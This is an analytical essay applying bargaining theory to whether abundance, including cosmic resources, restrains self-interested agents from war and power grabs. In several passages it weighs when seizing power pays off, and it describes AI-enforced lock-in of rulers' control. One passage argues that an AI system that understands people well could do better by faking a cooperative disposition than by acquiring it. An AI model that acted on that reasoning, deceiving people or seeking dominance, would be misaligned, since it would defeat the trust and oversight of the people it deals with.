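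Both sides lose by this. At a *δ* of 0.9, B can expect only 2.4 from the war, whereas splitting the output every year, with 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B, would be worth 6.6 to A and 3.4 to B. But A knows that next year B could expect 0.56 a year from a war, so B would have no reason to go on accepting 0.34.

The threshold depends on which side gets the savings from avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers and keeps the savings. A would then get 0.44 a year after the shift, and would fight only if *δ* were above about 0.79. Tingley finds the same general pattern in his bargaining model, where a greater likelihood of continued interaction makes war more likely when one side's bargaining strength is going to rise.

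Growth greatly lowers the threshold. The table changes only one thing in the example, the total output from next year on. Apart from the damage of war, that output is the same whoever controls it.

| Yearly output from next year on | A prefers war if *δ* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

B has to compensate A out of this year's output, and the bigger the future is, the less this year's output is worth by comparison. Drexler's thousandfold expansion therefore gives A a reason to attack even if A cares very little about next year. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* calls for the parties to anticipate the expansion, but anticipating it leads A to attack if A has linear utility and a rising rival.

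Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism, in which war becomes rational when power shifts by more than the parties would save by staying at peace. In his example, if the parties are very patient and war destroys 20% of everything, one side's chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points for war to be rational. If war destroys less, a smaller shift is enough. A war that delayed settlement by 10,000 years would destroy only about two millionths of the cosmic endowment, so a shift of about 0.0002 percentage points would be enough. The vastness of space therefore makes peace more fragile between patient parties who always want more.

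The same limits apply to the advantage of striking first. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, very patient parties have no stable peaceful division when each side's chance of winning is over 25 percentage points higher attacking than defending. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He also notes that some offensive technology may discourage war. If it makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mainly about survival have more to fear from fighting.

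*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race between states to build superintelligence. It argues that the race creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds, mainly because of the commitment problem. The example above suggests why. A state that expects its rival to get there first may have the stronger army for only another year, and the rival can't yet compensate it for what the rival will later be able to take.

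### What satiation changes

Now suppose that A is easily satisfied, and that 1% of yearly output brings it halfway to complete satisfaction. Its utility from a yearly share *x* is *x*/(*x* + 0.01). A 24% share gives it a utility of 0.96, while a war now gives it an expected utility of 0.69, because of the 30% chance of getting nothing. If A could count on 24%, it would choose peace however patient it was. About 2.2% a year would be enough, compared with 56% for the linear A.

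But B may not leave A that much. If B still concedes only what A could get by fighting, 0.4% of output is enough to keep A from going to war next year, since a satiable agent will accept very little to avoid a dangerous gamble. Foreseeing this, A prefers to fight now if *δ* is above about 0.43, compared with 0.58 for the linear A. Satiation on the declining side alone therefore makes war more likely, because it lets the rising side offer less.

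The result changes if B is satiable too. Pushing A from 2.2% down to 0.4% would add less than 0.0002 to B's utility, while a war would reduce it by about 0.3. If hard bargaining carried a one-in-1,600 risk of war, perhaps because B might misjudge how little A would accept, B would do better to leave A with 2.2%. If B's utility were linear, it would bargain hard unless the risk were above about 4%. So the declining party needs to know that the rising one is easily satisfied and will stay that way once it is strong.

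### Treaties and gradual transfers

A treaty can address the commitment problem by limiting the shift in power. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He sees an example in the European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the original linear example with a *δ* of 0.9, A would keep the peace this year if a treaty kept its chance of winning next year at 64% or more.

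Verification makes such limits believable, but only if inspectors find a breach while the other side is still strong enough to respond. If B can reverse the odds in a year, an inspection that takes eighteen months comes too late. Verification also doesn't help with a bare promise of good behaviour. A already understands what B wants, and watching B closely can't stop it from using its strength later. Fearon thinks Russia in 1914 may have wished it could promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

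Slowing the change gives B time to compensate A year by year. At a *δ* of 0.9, A will keep the peace if its chance of winning falls by no more than about 6 percentage points a year, so a steady fall from 0.7 to 0.3 must take at least about seven years. At 0.99 it must take about 72 years, and at 0.999999, which is patient enough to plan for distant galaxies, more than 700,000. That delay would put only about 0.014% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but it is hard to see how anyone could make B grow so slowly.

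Small steps also help when the parties are dividing a source of power. In 1939 the Finns refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because they feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which this problem causes no war as long as each small concession changes the odds only a little. War becomes possible when power jumps, as when one concession includes a mountain pass. In Powell's own version, war is certain only after a large jump, at least 25 points if fighting destroys 20% of output. A sudden breakthrough in weapons or AI could be a jump of that size.

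### Shared government and jointly built successors

The parties can also give future decisions to an institution that neither controls alone. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that is temporarily able to revolt. The elite is willing to promise higher taxes on itself to prevent a revolution, but the poor expect it to cancel the increase once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the median voter will set future taxes, and taking the vote away would require broad consent or a coup.

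This works only while a coup is difficult. Goldstein and Salib consider whether the threat of revolution might disappear in the far future, leaving elites with no special reason to share. They answer that new technology may make ordinary citizens more dangerous as well as easier to watch, and that an elite that used AI systems to suppress its subjects might face demands from those systems too. Neither answer offers much reassurance to subjects who lack dangerous technology and whose rulers have completely obedient AI systems.

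Shared government can also remove a ruler's private motive for war. Powell points out that a faction may start a war its country would be better off avoiding if victory would help it stay in power. Suppose peace gives a country 50, and a war has an even chance of giving it 80 or nothing. The country should prefer peace, because war would give it only 40 on average. But the governing faction takes 80% of whatever the country has and leaves the rest to the opposition. If it has only a 40% chance of staying in office in peacetime, it can expect 22 from peace. If victory would keep it in office for certain, it can expect 32 from war. If the constitution instead gave each faction half, whoever was in office, the governing faction could expect 25 from peace and 20 from war.

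Rivals with no common government might create one using AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have suggested that groups with different values could agree on a compromise and give AI systems goals that reflect it, so that the systems would keep carrying it out. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical. They note that liberal societies already have contracts, elections and laws, which bind people to different degrees and for different lengths of time, and they see no clear reason why the parties would prefer such a strong and long-lasting commitment.

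A in the example does have such a reason. It needs a promise that will still hold after it has lost the power to enforce it, and an ordinary contract between rival states will not hold. A jointly built system might enforce the promise, but it would have to be stronger than either party, and each party would have to be sure that the other had not secretly altered the system's goals. Handing over power all at once would also create a sudden shift, which is when the commitment problem is most dangerous. The parties would probably need to build the system and transfer power to it in small steps, while each could still stop the process.

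### Commitments that clash

Advanced AI systems might be able to make more binding commitments than states can, for instance by letting others inspect software that will carry out a promise whatever happens. B could then commit today to the deal that gives A 0.66 of the output every year, and the war would be unnecessary. But the same ability would also let agents commit to threats.

Suppose two equal parties are dividing a total of 100, and a war would destroy 20 and leave each with an expected 40. Before they talk, each can bind itself to fight unless it gets 59. If only one binds itself, the other is better off accepting 41 than fighting for an expected 40. If neither does, they split the total equally. If both do, they have to fight, because their demands add up to 118.

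When two linear parties must each choose without seeing what the other has done, both have a strong incentive to gamble on binding themselves. Compared with staying flexible, binding gains a party 9 if the other stays flexible and loses it 1 if the other also binds itself. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself with probability 0.9, so they go to war 81% of the time. Although both are fully rational and able to keep a promise, each ends up with 41.9 on average instead of the 50 it would get from an equal split.

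Satiation makes war much less likely. If 1% of the total brings each party halfway to complete satisfaction, the extra 9 is worth very little and a war would be a disaster. Each party then binds itself with a probability of about 0.6%, and both do so only about once in 27,000 cases. However, a resource-hungry rival can easily exploit a satiable party by binding itself first and demanding nearly everything, because the satiable party will usually do better to give in.

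Better ways of making commitments could reduce the danger for both kinds of party. Each could make its demand conditional, so that if the other has made a demand too, both fall back on an agreed division. This works only if each side can read the other's commitment in time. The fallback divisions also have to match. If each side insists on its own idea of a fair share, they can still end up in a war that both were trying to avoid.

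## Whether the far future should count in the decision

In the examples of conflict, each agent had a fixed level of patience. Critics of long-horizon reasoning doubt that a self-interested agent should be so patient. If they are right, most of the cosmic endowment should not count in its decision.

### Discounting

An agent that discounts at 1% a year values a benefit 1,000 years away at about 1/21,000 of the same benefit today. For a benefit a million years away, the fraction has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for even all the stars in the observable universe to offset.

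Discounting doesn't weaken restraint if sharing and winning pay off on the same dates, because it shrinks every term in the break-even formula equally. It matters because a grab can pay off before the abundance arrives. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a peaceful share is worth 40 a year in today's world and 90 a year after a great expansion, while victory is worth 100 a year throughout and failure nothing. The break-even probability is then

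$$p^* = 0.4 + 0.5D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{(1+r)^T}$$

where *r* is the yearly discount rate, *T* is the number of years until the expansion, and *D* is the fraction of the agent's total concern that falls after it.

| Discount rate | Expansion in 10 years | In 50 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| 1% | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| 5% | 71% | 44% | 40% |

If an agent discounts the future by 1% a year or more, a wait of 1,000 years removes practically all the restraint that abundance provides, while a wait of ten years leaves much of it even at 5%. So discounting is a serious objection to relying on distant galaxies, but a much weaker one to relying on an economic boom that the agent expects within a decade.

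Two agents may discount at the same rate for different reasons. One may have a pure time preference, which means that it wants a benefit less simply because it comes later, even if the benefit is certain. The other may discount for risk, because the benefit may never come or the agent may not be there to enjoy it. (Economists also discount because people expect to be richer later, but the utility curve already allows for that.)

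Self-interest is no basis for criticizing a pure time preference, because that preference is part of what the agent wants, just as Parfit's imagined man doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays. Discounting for risk depends on the agent's beliefs, which should change if its prospects improve. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more actors will be patient once extreme life extension or storing minds digitally becomes possible, and that those who expect this soon may be patient already. Goldstein and Salib add that a being that expects to live for millennia has personal reasons to care about the distant future even if it cares about nobody else.

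Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that nobody should put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs coming in our time below about 1%, given how unreliable technological forecasts have been. Even a 1% chance can matter a lot. A ruler who expects to live another forty years, but thinks he has a 1% chance of living another million, can expect 10,000 years from that chance. If he values every year equally, it counts for 250 times as much as the forty.

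However, MacAskill points out that rulers with indefinite lifespans would have more reason to entrench themselves, since they would enjoy the benefits of power for much longer. Their rivals would also have more reason to resist, because they could no longer wait for a dictator to die.

None of this changes a pure time preference, but others may be able to pay an impatient agent early. MacAskill lists differences in time preference among the reasons for groups to trade. In the example, an agent that discounts at 1% and expects the expansion in 1,000 years could sell its distant claims to a patient neighbour for a larger share of today's wealth. If this raised the yearly value of peace from 40 to 70, the agent's break-even probability would rise from 40% to 70%. The neighbour would have to spread the payments out, because an agent that has been paid in full has little reason to keep the deal.

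### Whether the agent and its aims will last

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing control or changing its goals, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being in control with the same goals after 10,000 years. To have a 50% chance after a million years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million.

The risk of losing power may fall over time, though. MacAskill describes leaders who are fairly sure of holding power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders have a 10% risk of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves with each later period, they have about an 81% chance of staying in power for ever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, their chance of still being in power drops to about 35% after 10,000 years and keeps falling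 towards zero. To have a lasting chance of survival, they need their yearly risk to more than halve each time the period doubles.

MacAskill also explains how leaders might achieve this. They could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it control of all military and police machines. They could store copies of the system in many places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. They might also live indefinitely, design the values of their successors, or alter their own minds so that no argument could change their aims.

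But such measures work best for an agent that already controls everything. Goldstein and Salib observe that the standard argument for permanent lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. An agent that wants its aims to last forever therefore has a reason to seek that dominance.

Total control may not be necessary. MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves with a treaty enforced by AI systems, and that star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross many light years in view of the defender, who could surround its star with dust that would wreck fast-moving craft, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for. But if everyone can keep what they first receive, the first division of the stars becomes permanent, which gives a resource-hungry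 agent more reason to fight before it happens.

Whether the wish to last favours restraint depends on whether the agent would be safer as a ruler or as a neighbour. Suppose that a peaceful share is worth 90 a year and victory 100 a year, that failure is worth nothing, and that the agent doesn't discount. If it runs a constant yearly risk *h* of losing everything, it can expect to last about 1/*h* years. The break-even probability is therefore

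$$p^* = 0.9 \times \frac{h_{\text{ruler}}}{h_{\text{neighbour}}}$$

The break-even probability of victory is 90% if ruling alone leaves the yearly risk unchanged, and 45% if it halves the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. If ruling alone would double the risk, even certain victory isn't worth having. Over a long horizon, a modest difference in safety can easily outweigh satiation. Even an agent that valued its peaceful share as much as the whole would break even at a 50% chance of victory if ruling alone halved its risk.

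It isn't obvious which position is safer. A sole ruler has no outside rivals, but it has nobody to correct its mistakes. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracies can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies even if voters can't identify the best policy in advance, and that this ability will become more valuable as uncertainty grows. MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to reduce leaders' errors, which would help a sole ruler too.

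Winning a war can protect an agent from overthrow by a rival, but it doesn't stop the agent's own goals from changing. If those goals are just as likely to change whether the agent shares or wins, the risk of change reduces the value of both outcomes by the same factor and, unlike the risk of overthrow, doesn't affect the break-even probability.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can't foresee most of the consequences of our acts. Hilary Greaves refined the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016) by distinguishing two kinds of case. In some, the unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. In others, there are real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Both philosophers were writing about morality,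 but a selfish agent faces the same difficulty. If it can't foresee the distant effects of sharing or grabbing, those effects give it no reason to do either.

If the distant effects cancel out, the agent can base its decision on the years it can foresee. Suppose it can foresee 200 years, it doesn't discount, and the expansion in the earlier example comes after 50 years. Its break-even probability is then about 78%. Distant galaxies no longer count in favor of restraint, but nearer abundance still does. If the agent can foresee only 30 years, the break-even probability is 40%, and the abundance comes too late to influence its choice.

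The decision is harder for an agent that has good arguments on both sides and can't say, for example, whether the chance that a peace will last is 5% or 95%. If it would need a 99% chance of winning to attack under a fully reliable peace, its break-even probability lies anywhere between 5% and 94%. An agent with even odds of winning then can't use the formula to decide whether to attack. It may fall back on habit, law or short-term interest, any of which could favour either course.

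MacAskill replies to the related objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. He expects AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power, among other things, to have lasting and predictable effects.

His reply is a problem for defenders of restraint, because a successful and permanent power grab is that kind of event. A victor can plan its own future, whereas a party to a settlement has to predict how its many independent neighbours will behave over a very long time. Uncertainty may therefore count more against sharing than against winning.

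On the other side, a grab is hard to undo, while an agent that holds back can sometimes reconsider once it knows more. This is a good reason to wait if the opportunity will last, but waiting isn't a commitment to peace. Neighbours who realise that the agent is only keeping its options open may strike first.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to hold that, however good a sure thing is, a tiny chance of something vastly better can be worth more. Harris's *Summary* of a paper on the subject gives the example of a donor with £1,500. She can pay for mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or fund a project to run minds on computers indefinitely, though the project's own staff think it is very unlikely to succeed. A fanatic will choose the project if the possible benefit is large enough.

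Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this is hard to avoid without accepting something equally strange. Suppose an agent is sure of getting one planet, and someone repeatedly offers it ten times as much in exchange for a 0.1% cut in its chance of getting anything. Each trade looks attractive. But after 10,000 trades, the agent has about one chance in 22,000 of getting anything, and further trades can make the chance as small as one likes.

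Beckstead and Thomas call an agent that accepts every trade reckless. One that refuses at some point is timid, because it passes up a huge gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to approve of each trade but not of the whole series. This means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

The argument from abundance works best on timid agents, and an agent with a bounded utility curve becomes timid once it is nearly satisfied. But timidity has its own problems. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that those who reject fanaticism must let their judgements depend on remote events that their choices can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This might happen if moral value has a ceiling, because the value of any new good then depends on how much good the world already contains. A selfish agent can mostly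 ignore this problem, because its satisfaction depends on what it has itself and not on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

For reckless agents, small probabilities can justify an attack as easily as restraint. Suppose an agent with linear utility can have a million stars in peace, or attack with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning $10^{20}$ stars. The attack has an expected value of 100 billion stars, so the agent should attack. But if it also sees a one-in-a-million chance that holding back will eventually bring it half of those $10^{20}$ stars, that chance is worth 50 trillion stars, and it should hold back. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) defines fanaticism to cover tiny chances of extreme disaster as well as of enormous gain. A remote possibility that peace would end in something far worse than defeat could therefore reverse the decision again. The agent follows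 whichever speculation involves the biggest number, with hardly any evidence for any of them.

An agent could instead ignore all very small probabilities. The *Summary* of a paper by Petra Kosonen describes this as protection against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't rule out. An agent that ignored any chance below one in a million would also ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of conquering the universe.

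But the same rule would also make the agent ignore small chances of failure. A satiated agent with half of the reachable stars normally needs near-certainty before it will risk them. Under this rule, it would treat a one in two million chance of losing as zero and attack for an almost worthless gain. The rule is meant to prevent reckless decisions, but it would remove restraint from the agents closest to a decisive advantage.

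Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a complete ban on trading sure goods for long shots conflicts with several very plausible principles. Even an agent with bounded utility will accept a long shot if it has little enough to lose. If its utility follows the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), an agent with a millionth of a unit of resources has a utility of about one millionth, so a one-in-100,000 chance of complete satisfaction is worth ten times as much to it. An agent that wants little is therefore safe for its neighbours only if they leave it enough resources to make such gambles unattractive.

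### Delay against risk

*Astronomical Waste* is best known for weighing delay against danger. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars and could support $10^{23}$ people. More than ten trillion potential lives are therefore lost for every second that settling it is delayed, which seems to be a reason to settle it as quickly as possible.

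Because galaxies last for billions of years, delaying their settlement by decades would lose only a tiny fraction of their total value, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose all of it. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If Ord is right that each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

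Bostrom's conclusion applies to people who want as many good lives as possible. For them, human extinction may be a smaller loss than he assumed, because another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same space. MacAskill thinks the chance of each is about even or better, and suggests that this could make preventing extinction worth 75% less. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would still be worth over 2.5 million years of delay. A selfish agent should not make this adjustment, because it gains nothing from whoever settles the stars after its death.

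An agent that is secure and expects to live indefinitely should almost never take a risk merely to save time. Waiting 1,000 years puts only about one in every 5 million galaxies out of reach. If the agent can use that time to negotiate a settlement that lowers its chance of losing everything by just one in a million, it gains five times as much as it loses.

An insecure agent can use the same reasoning to justify an attack. Suppose it runs a 1% risk each year that a rival will destroy it. A pre-emptive strike would end the danger if it succeeded, but would have a 5% chance of failing, which would be fatal. If a secure peace is more than five years away, striking now carries less risk than waiting. The rival can do the same calculation, and each side's preparations increase the yearly risk for the other. Patience then depends on reducing that risk, which emphasizing the abundance of cosmic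 resources won't do.

Moral aims can have the same effect. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically limits what civilisation could achieve. A zealot who believes his rival's victory would impose such a limit may think a war to prevent it is well worth fighting, even if it delays settlement by 10,000 years.

An ageing agent is in a similar position to one with a dangerous rival. Bostrom recognises that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive must balance safety against speed, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. A ruler with a 1% chance of dying each year loses as much of his personal stake by waiting one year as an immortal would by waiting 50 million years. If he thought that seizing power would bring life extension a year sooner, he might accept nearly an extra percentage point of risk.

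By contrast, Bostrom and colleagues note that someone who heavily discounts later years of life might prefer superintelligent AI to arrive only when he is close to death, because its arrival could be dangerous. He would be willing to wait only because he cares little about what comes later.

### Satiation and the appeal of cosmic scale

The premise that extra resources soon add little is hard to reconcile with the premise that the far future matters a great deal. On the bounded curve used earlier, half of a thousandfold expansion gives an agent 99.8% of the utility it could ever have. All the galaxies could add only another 0.2 percentage points, so the agent has nearly all its reasons for restraint without them. An agent with linear utility cares a lot about the number of stars, but it wants all of them, because half are worth only half as much. Cosmic scale therefore seems to give neither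 agent much more reason for restraint.

An optimistic idealist can have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on satiation. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that has a 20% chance of seizing power and steering society to 50% of the greatest possible value. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45%. Trying to seize power has an expected value of 10%, so the group should hold back. But if it thought democracy would achieve only 8%, it should try to seize power. The group holds back because it expects a peaceful future to go well. The number of stars doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies the value of both options equally.

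Agents with logarithmic utility partly escape the dilemma, because going from a thousandfold expansion to the full endowment raises their break-even probability from 91% to 98.5%. If they see only a 1% chance that anyone will ever settle those stars, the break-even probability stays just above 91%. These agents would also take reckless gambles in principle, because their utility has no upper bound, but the physical universe limits how large a prize can be. They would give up a guaranteed 66 doublings, the value of the full endowment, for a one-in-a-million chance of more only if the prize were at least 66 million doublings.

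An agent whose desires level off only at a very large scale has little selfish reason for restraint when there is little to share. For example, an agent that needs a billion stars to be half satisfied would behave like a linear agent if it and a rival could only ever share the solar system, and would attack at anything better than even odds. If they could share $10^{20}$ stars, half would satisfy it almost completely, so it would attack only if its chance of winning were close to 100%.

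This agent would still have reason for restraint if it heavily doubted or discounted the far future, because it values the solar system so little compared with its share of the stars. Even if it gave the settled future only a billionth of its total concern, its break-even probability would be 75%. However, settlers would need thousands of years to reach a billion stars, so a pure time preference of 1% a year would remove that reason. The agent would also have to trust its rival to hand over the agent's share. It is also hard to know whether any ruler or AI system has desires like this, because an agent with them would look insatiable in any test with smaller stakes.

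Another possible exception is an agent that wants only a modest income each year but wants it for as long as possible. This agent cares enormously about the far future, yet a tiny fraction of the stars would satisfy it. It has almost no reason to attack for more resources, but it can have a strong reason to attack if it fears others will destroy it. Its choice depends almost entirely on whether it would survive longer by ruling the others or by living alongside them, so it is also the agent most easily persuaded to strike first.

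Agents with several desires, like the mixed agent described earlier, may become harder to satisfy as they grow richer. MacAskill sees this as a reason to divide the stars early. People who bargain before they are rich might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they have plenty of those goods, they will be bargaining over desires for which each additional resource matters as much as the last. An early agreement therefore helps only if it still binds the parties after they become harder to satisfy.

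## Whether restraint extends to impartial treatment

An early agreement over the stars protects the parties that sign it. Most people, and all animals, would have no part in the negotiations because nobody would need their consent. An agent with good selfish reasons not to attack its rivals may have none for treating everyone else well.

### Four ways to treat others

An agent can leave others alone, neither taking from them nor giving them anything. It can guarantee a floor, a minimum that everyone gets however weak they are. It can accept shares that depend on each party's bargaining power. Or it can be impartial and give everyone's interests equal weight.

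Suppose three countries with equal populations and needs hold one unit of resources each, and 97 more units are about to become available. One country is strong, another is weak but armed, and the third can neither fight nor produce anything the others want.

| Treatment | Strong | Weak but armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving others alone | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| A floor of 3 units | 94 | 3 | 3 |
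| Bargained shares | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Equal weight | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The strong country can leave the others alone and still claim all the new resources, since they belong to nobody, while the others stay as poor as they were. Under bargained shares, the two armed countries divide everything, including the unarmed country's single unit, so bargaining power alone doesn't even guarantee that the weakest keep what they have.

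Equal weight does not always mean equal shares. If one of the three countries had twice the population of each of the others, an impartial agent would give it half of everything. The agent would also give more to anyone who benefited more from each unit.

### A floor for everyone

Epsilon-magnanimity amounts to a floor, such as the payment of $40,000 a year to everyone that Bostrom and colleagues describe. That payment would take 5% of world output after the economy had doubled about six times. They note that the ten richest Americans already give away about twice that percentage on average. If the powerful were willing to give only 0.1%, the economy would have to double about twelve times to fund the same payment.

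Once 0.1% of a rich state's resources is enough to give everyone an excellent life, it matters a great deal whether the state gives 0.1% or nothing, and much less whether it gives 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that, in a world of plenty, raising the average level of altruism matters less than making sure it isn't zero. They imagine a planner who cares mainly about people's wish for cheap meat but also slightly about animals. She allows factory farming in a poor economy but restricts it once the economy is rich enough. If she didn't care about animals at all, she would never restrict it.

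A little concern for others is enough if the agent's utility follows the bounded curve used earlier, *x*/(*x* + 1). An agent with 1,000 units that gives one away loses about a millionth of a point of utility, so it will provide the floor if it values other people's welfare at more than a millionth of its own complete satisfaction. An agent with linear utility loses a thousandth of what it has, so it needs about a thousand times as much concern. An agent with no concern won't give up even that millionth unless it gets something in return.

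Bostrom and colleagues support the floor by arguing that many people alive now would prefer such a future, that powerful actors should allow for the chance that they are wrong to doubt some moral claims, and that some actors want to be generous or feel obliged to be. They also argue that everyone exposed to the risks of advanced AI deserves a share of the benefits, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. These reasons appeal to agents with some concern for others or for morality. A purely selfish agent might promise a floor while it still needed public support, but would have no reason to keep the promise afterwards.

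A floor is also more likely if several actors have influence. Suppose each powerful actor has a 20% chance of caring nothing for anyone else. The chance that no one with power wants a floor is then 20% if one actor controls everything, but about 0.03% if five independent actors share control. However, one caring actor is enough only if it has the resources to provide the floor itself and the others don't stop it. Bostrom and colleagues limit their proposal to wants that meet little opposition except over the resources they take, so it doesn't cover a floor for a group that powerful people hate.

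### Shares that follow bargaining power

In the table, the strong country and the weak armed one divide 100 units. A war would destroy 20 of them, and the strong side would take 95% of the rest, leaving it with 76 units and the weak side with 4. If they keep the peace and split the 20 units saved equally, the strong side gets 86 and the weak side 14.

Each side gains ten units compared with war, which seems fair if war is the right starting point. But an impartial judge would give them 50 each, and the strong side would rather fight than accept that.

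Abundance doesn't change these proportions. If every quantity in the example grew a thousandfold, the split would be 86,000 to 14,000. The weak side would be far richer, but its share would rise only if war became more destructive or the odds became more even. If war destroyed one unit and the strong side would take 99.9% of the rest, splitting the gain from avoiding war equally would leave the weak side with 0.6 of the 100 units.

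Being easily satisfied makes the strong side concede more if war is a gamble. Suppose the strong side has a 95% chance of taking everything that survives and a 5% chance of getting nothing, and both sides have the bounded utility curve. The strong side would then accept as little as 15 units to avoid war, but the weak side would accept about a twentieth of a unit. Under a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, the two sides agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility over having no deal. Here the strong side gets about 82 units and the weak side 18. That is still far from equal, although 18 units give the weak side about 95% of the utility it could ever have.

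So bargaining can satisfy every participant without treating them impartially. The unarmed country gets nothing because the others lose nothing if it refuses a deal.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest supports much of ordinary morality. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who have the same disposition, because agents who have it do better in their dealings with one another. Once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is also rational.

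Gauthier calls such an agent a constrained maximiser. It keeps to a fair joint plan with anyone it expects to do the same, even when cheating would bring it more. It does so even if the other party has already done its part, nobody is watching and they will never meet again. With known cheats, it acts in its own interest as any other maximiser would. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 points each, while two ordinary maximisers get 1 each.

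The disposition benefits an agent only if agents can tell well enough who has it. Suppose half of all agents are constrained, and that two constrained agents recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both cheat. With the same payoffs, being constrained is the better strategy as long as cheats fool constrained agents less than 36% of the time. An AI system that understood people far better than they understood it might fool them more often than that, in which case it would do better to fake the disposition than to acquire it.

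One objection is that a disposition can be worth acquiring but not worth acting on. Suppose an eccentric pays you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to pull out a handful of your hair whenever you hear a certain word. Pressing the button is rational. But once you have the money, it is hard to see what you gain by pulling out your hair when you hear the word. Gauthier also wants people to follow not just their actual promises but any terms they would have agreed to in an imagined negotiation, and an agent would have agreed to all sorts of strange things in some imagined situation.

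Gauthier replies that following these terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people who value voluntary association, but a selfish agent may not care about it.

The starting point of the bargain is another difficulty. Under Gauthier's rule, each side gives up the same proportion of the most it could gain. If war is the starting point, the armed countries in the example could each gain up to 20 units, so each gives up ten and the result is again 86 to 14. But Gauthier rejects that starting point because he requires that bargainers not make others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. If each country could have produced 40 units alone and they can produce 100 together, his rule gives them 50 each.

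That looks much more like impartial treatment, but the fairness comes from the ban on using force to improve one's position before bargaining. The strong side can expect 76 units from war, so it needs a selfish reason to accept 50. If both sides were strong, they might gain from agreeing in advance not to threaten each other, but a side that is sure to win most of what survives has much less to gain from such an agreement.

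Critics also complain that Gauthier gives the wrong reason for decency. On his view, beating up a homeless man is wrong because it breaks a bargain that benefits the attacker, and the man's pain matters only indirectly. This is a serious problem for a theory of morality, but not for the argument from abundance, which offers only selfish reasons.

More importantly here, Gauthier's view offers little to the weak. Suppose Big and Little can each give himself one happy day or give the other two. Both gain by agreeing to help each other, since each then gets two happy days instead of one. But suppose Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he has no reason to make the agreement, and Gauthier's theory gives Little no protection.

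### Those who can neither resist nor contribute

Hume described this limit in the eighteenth century, in *Of Justice*. He imagined rational creatures living among us, too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that the rules of justice would not apply to them, so our kindness would be their only protection. *Hume on Resentment* explains that, for Hume, true society includes only rough equals, whose interests help determine the conventions that create duties of justice.

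Hume also considered a world so abundant that everyone had all they could want without work or uncertainty. He believed that justice exists only because it is useful, and that nobody in such a world would need rules about property. But his argument applies only if the abundance reaches everyone by itself. If one party owns the machines and the stars, people without power still depend on rules or kindness to get any of it.

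These two cases show why the premise about the weak is harder to support than the others. Abundance makes it easier for the strong to be kind, but it is rough equality that makes justice in their interest. An extremely abundant future may also be extremely unequal. The weak could then rely only on kindness, unless the strong feared that someone even stronger would judge how they had behaved.

### Insurance before the winner is known

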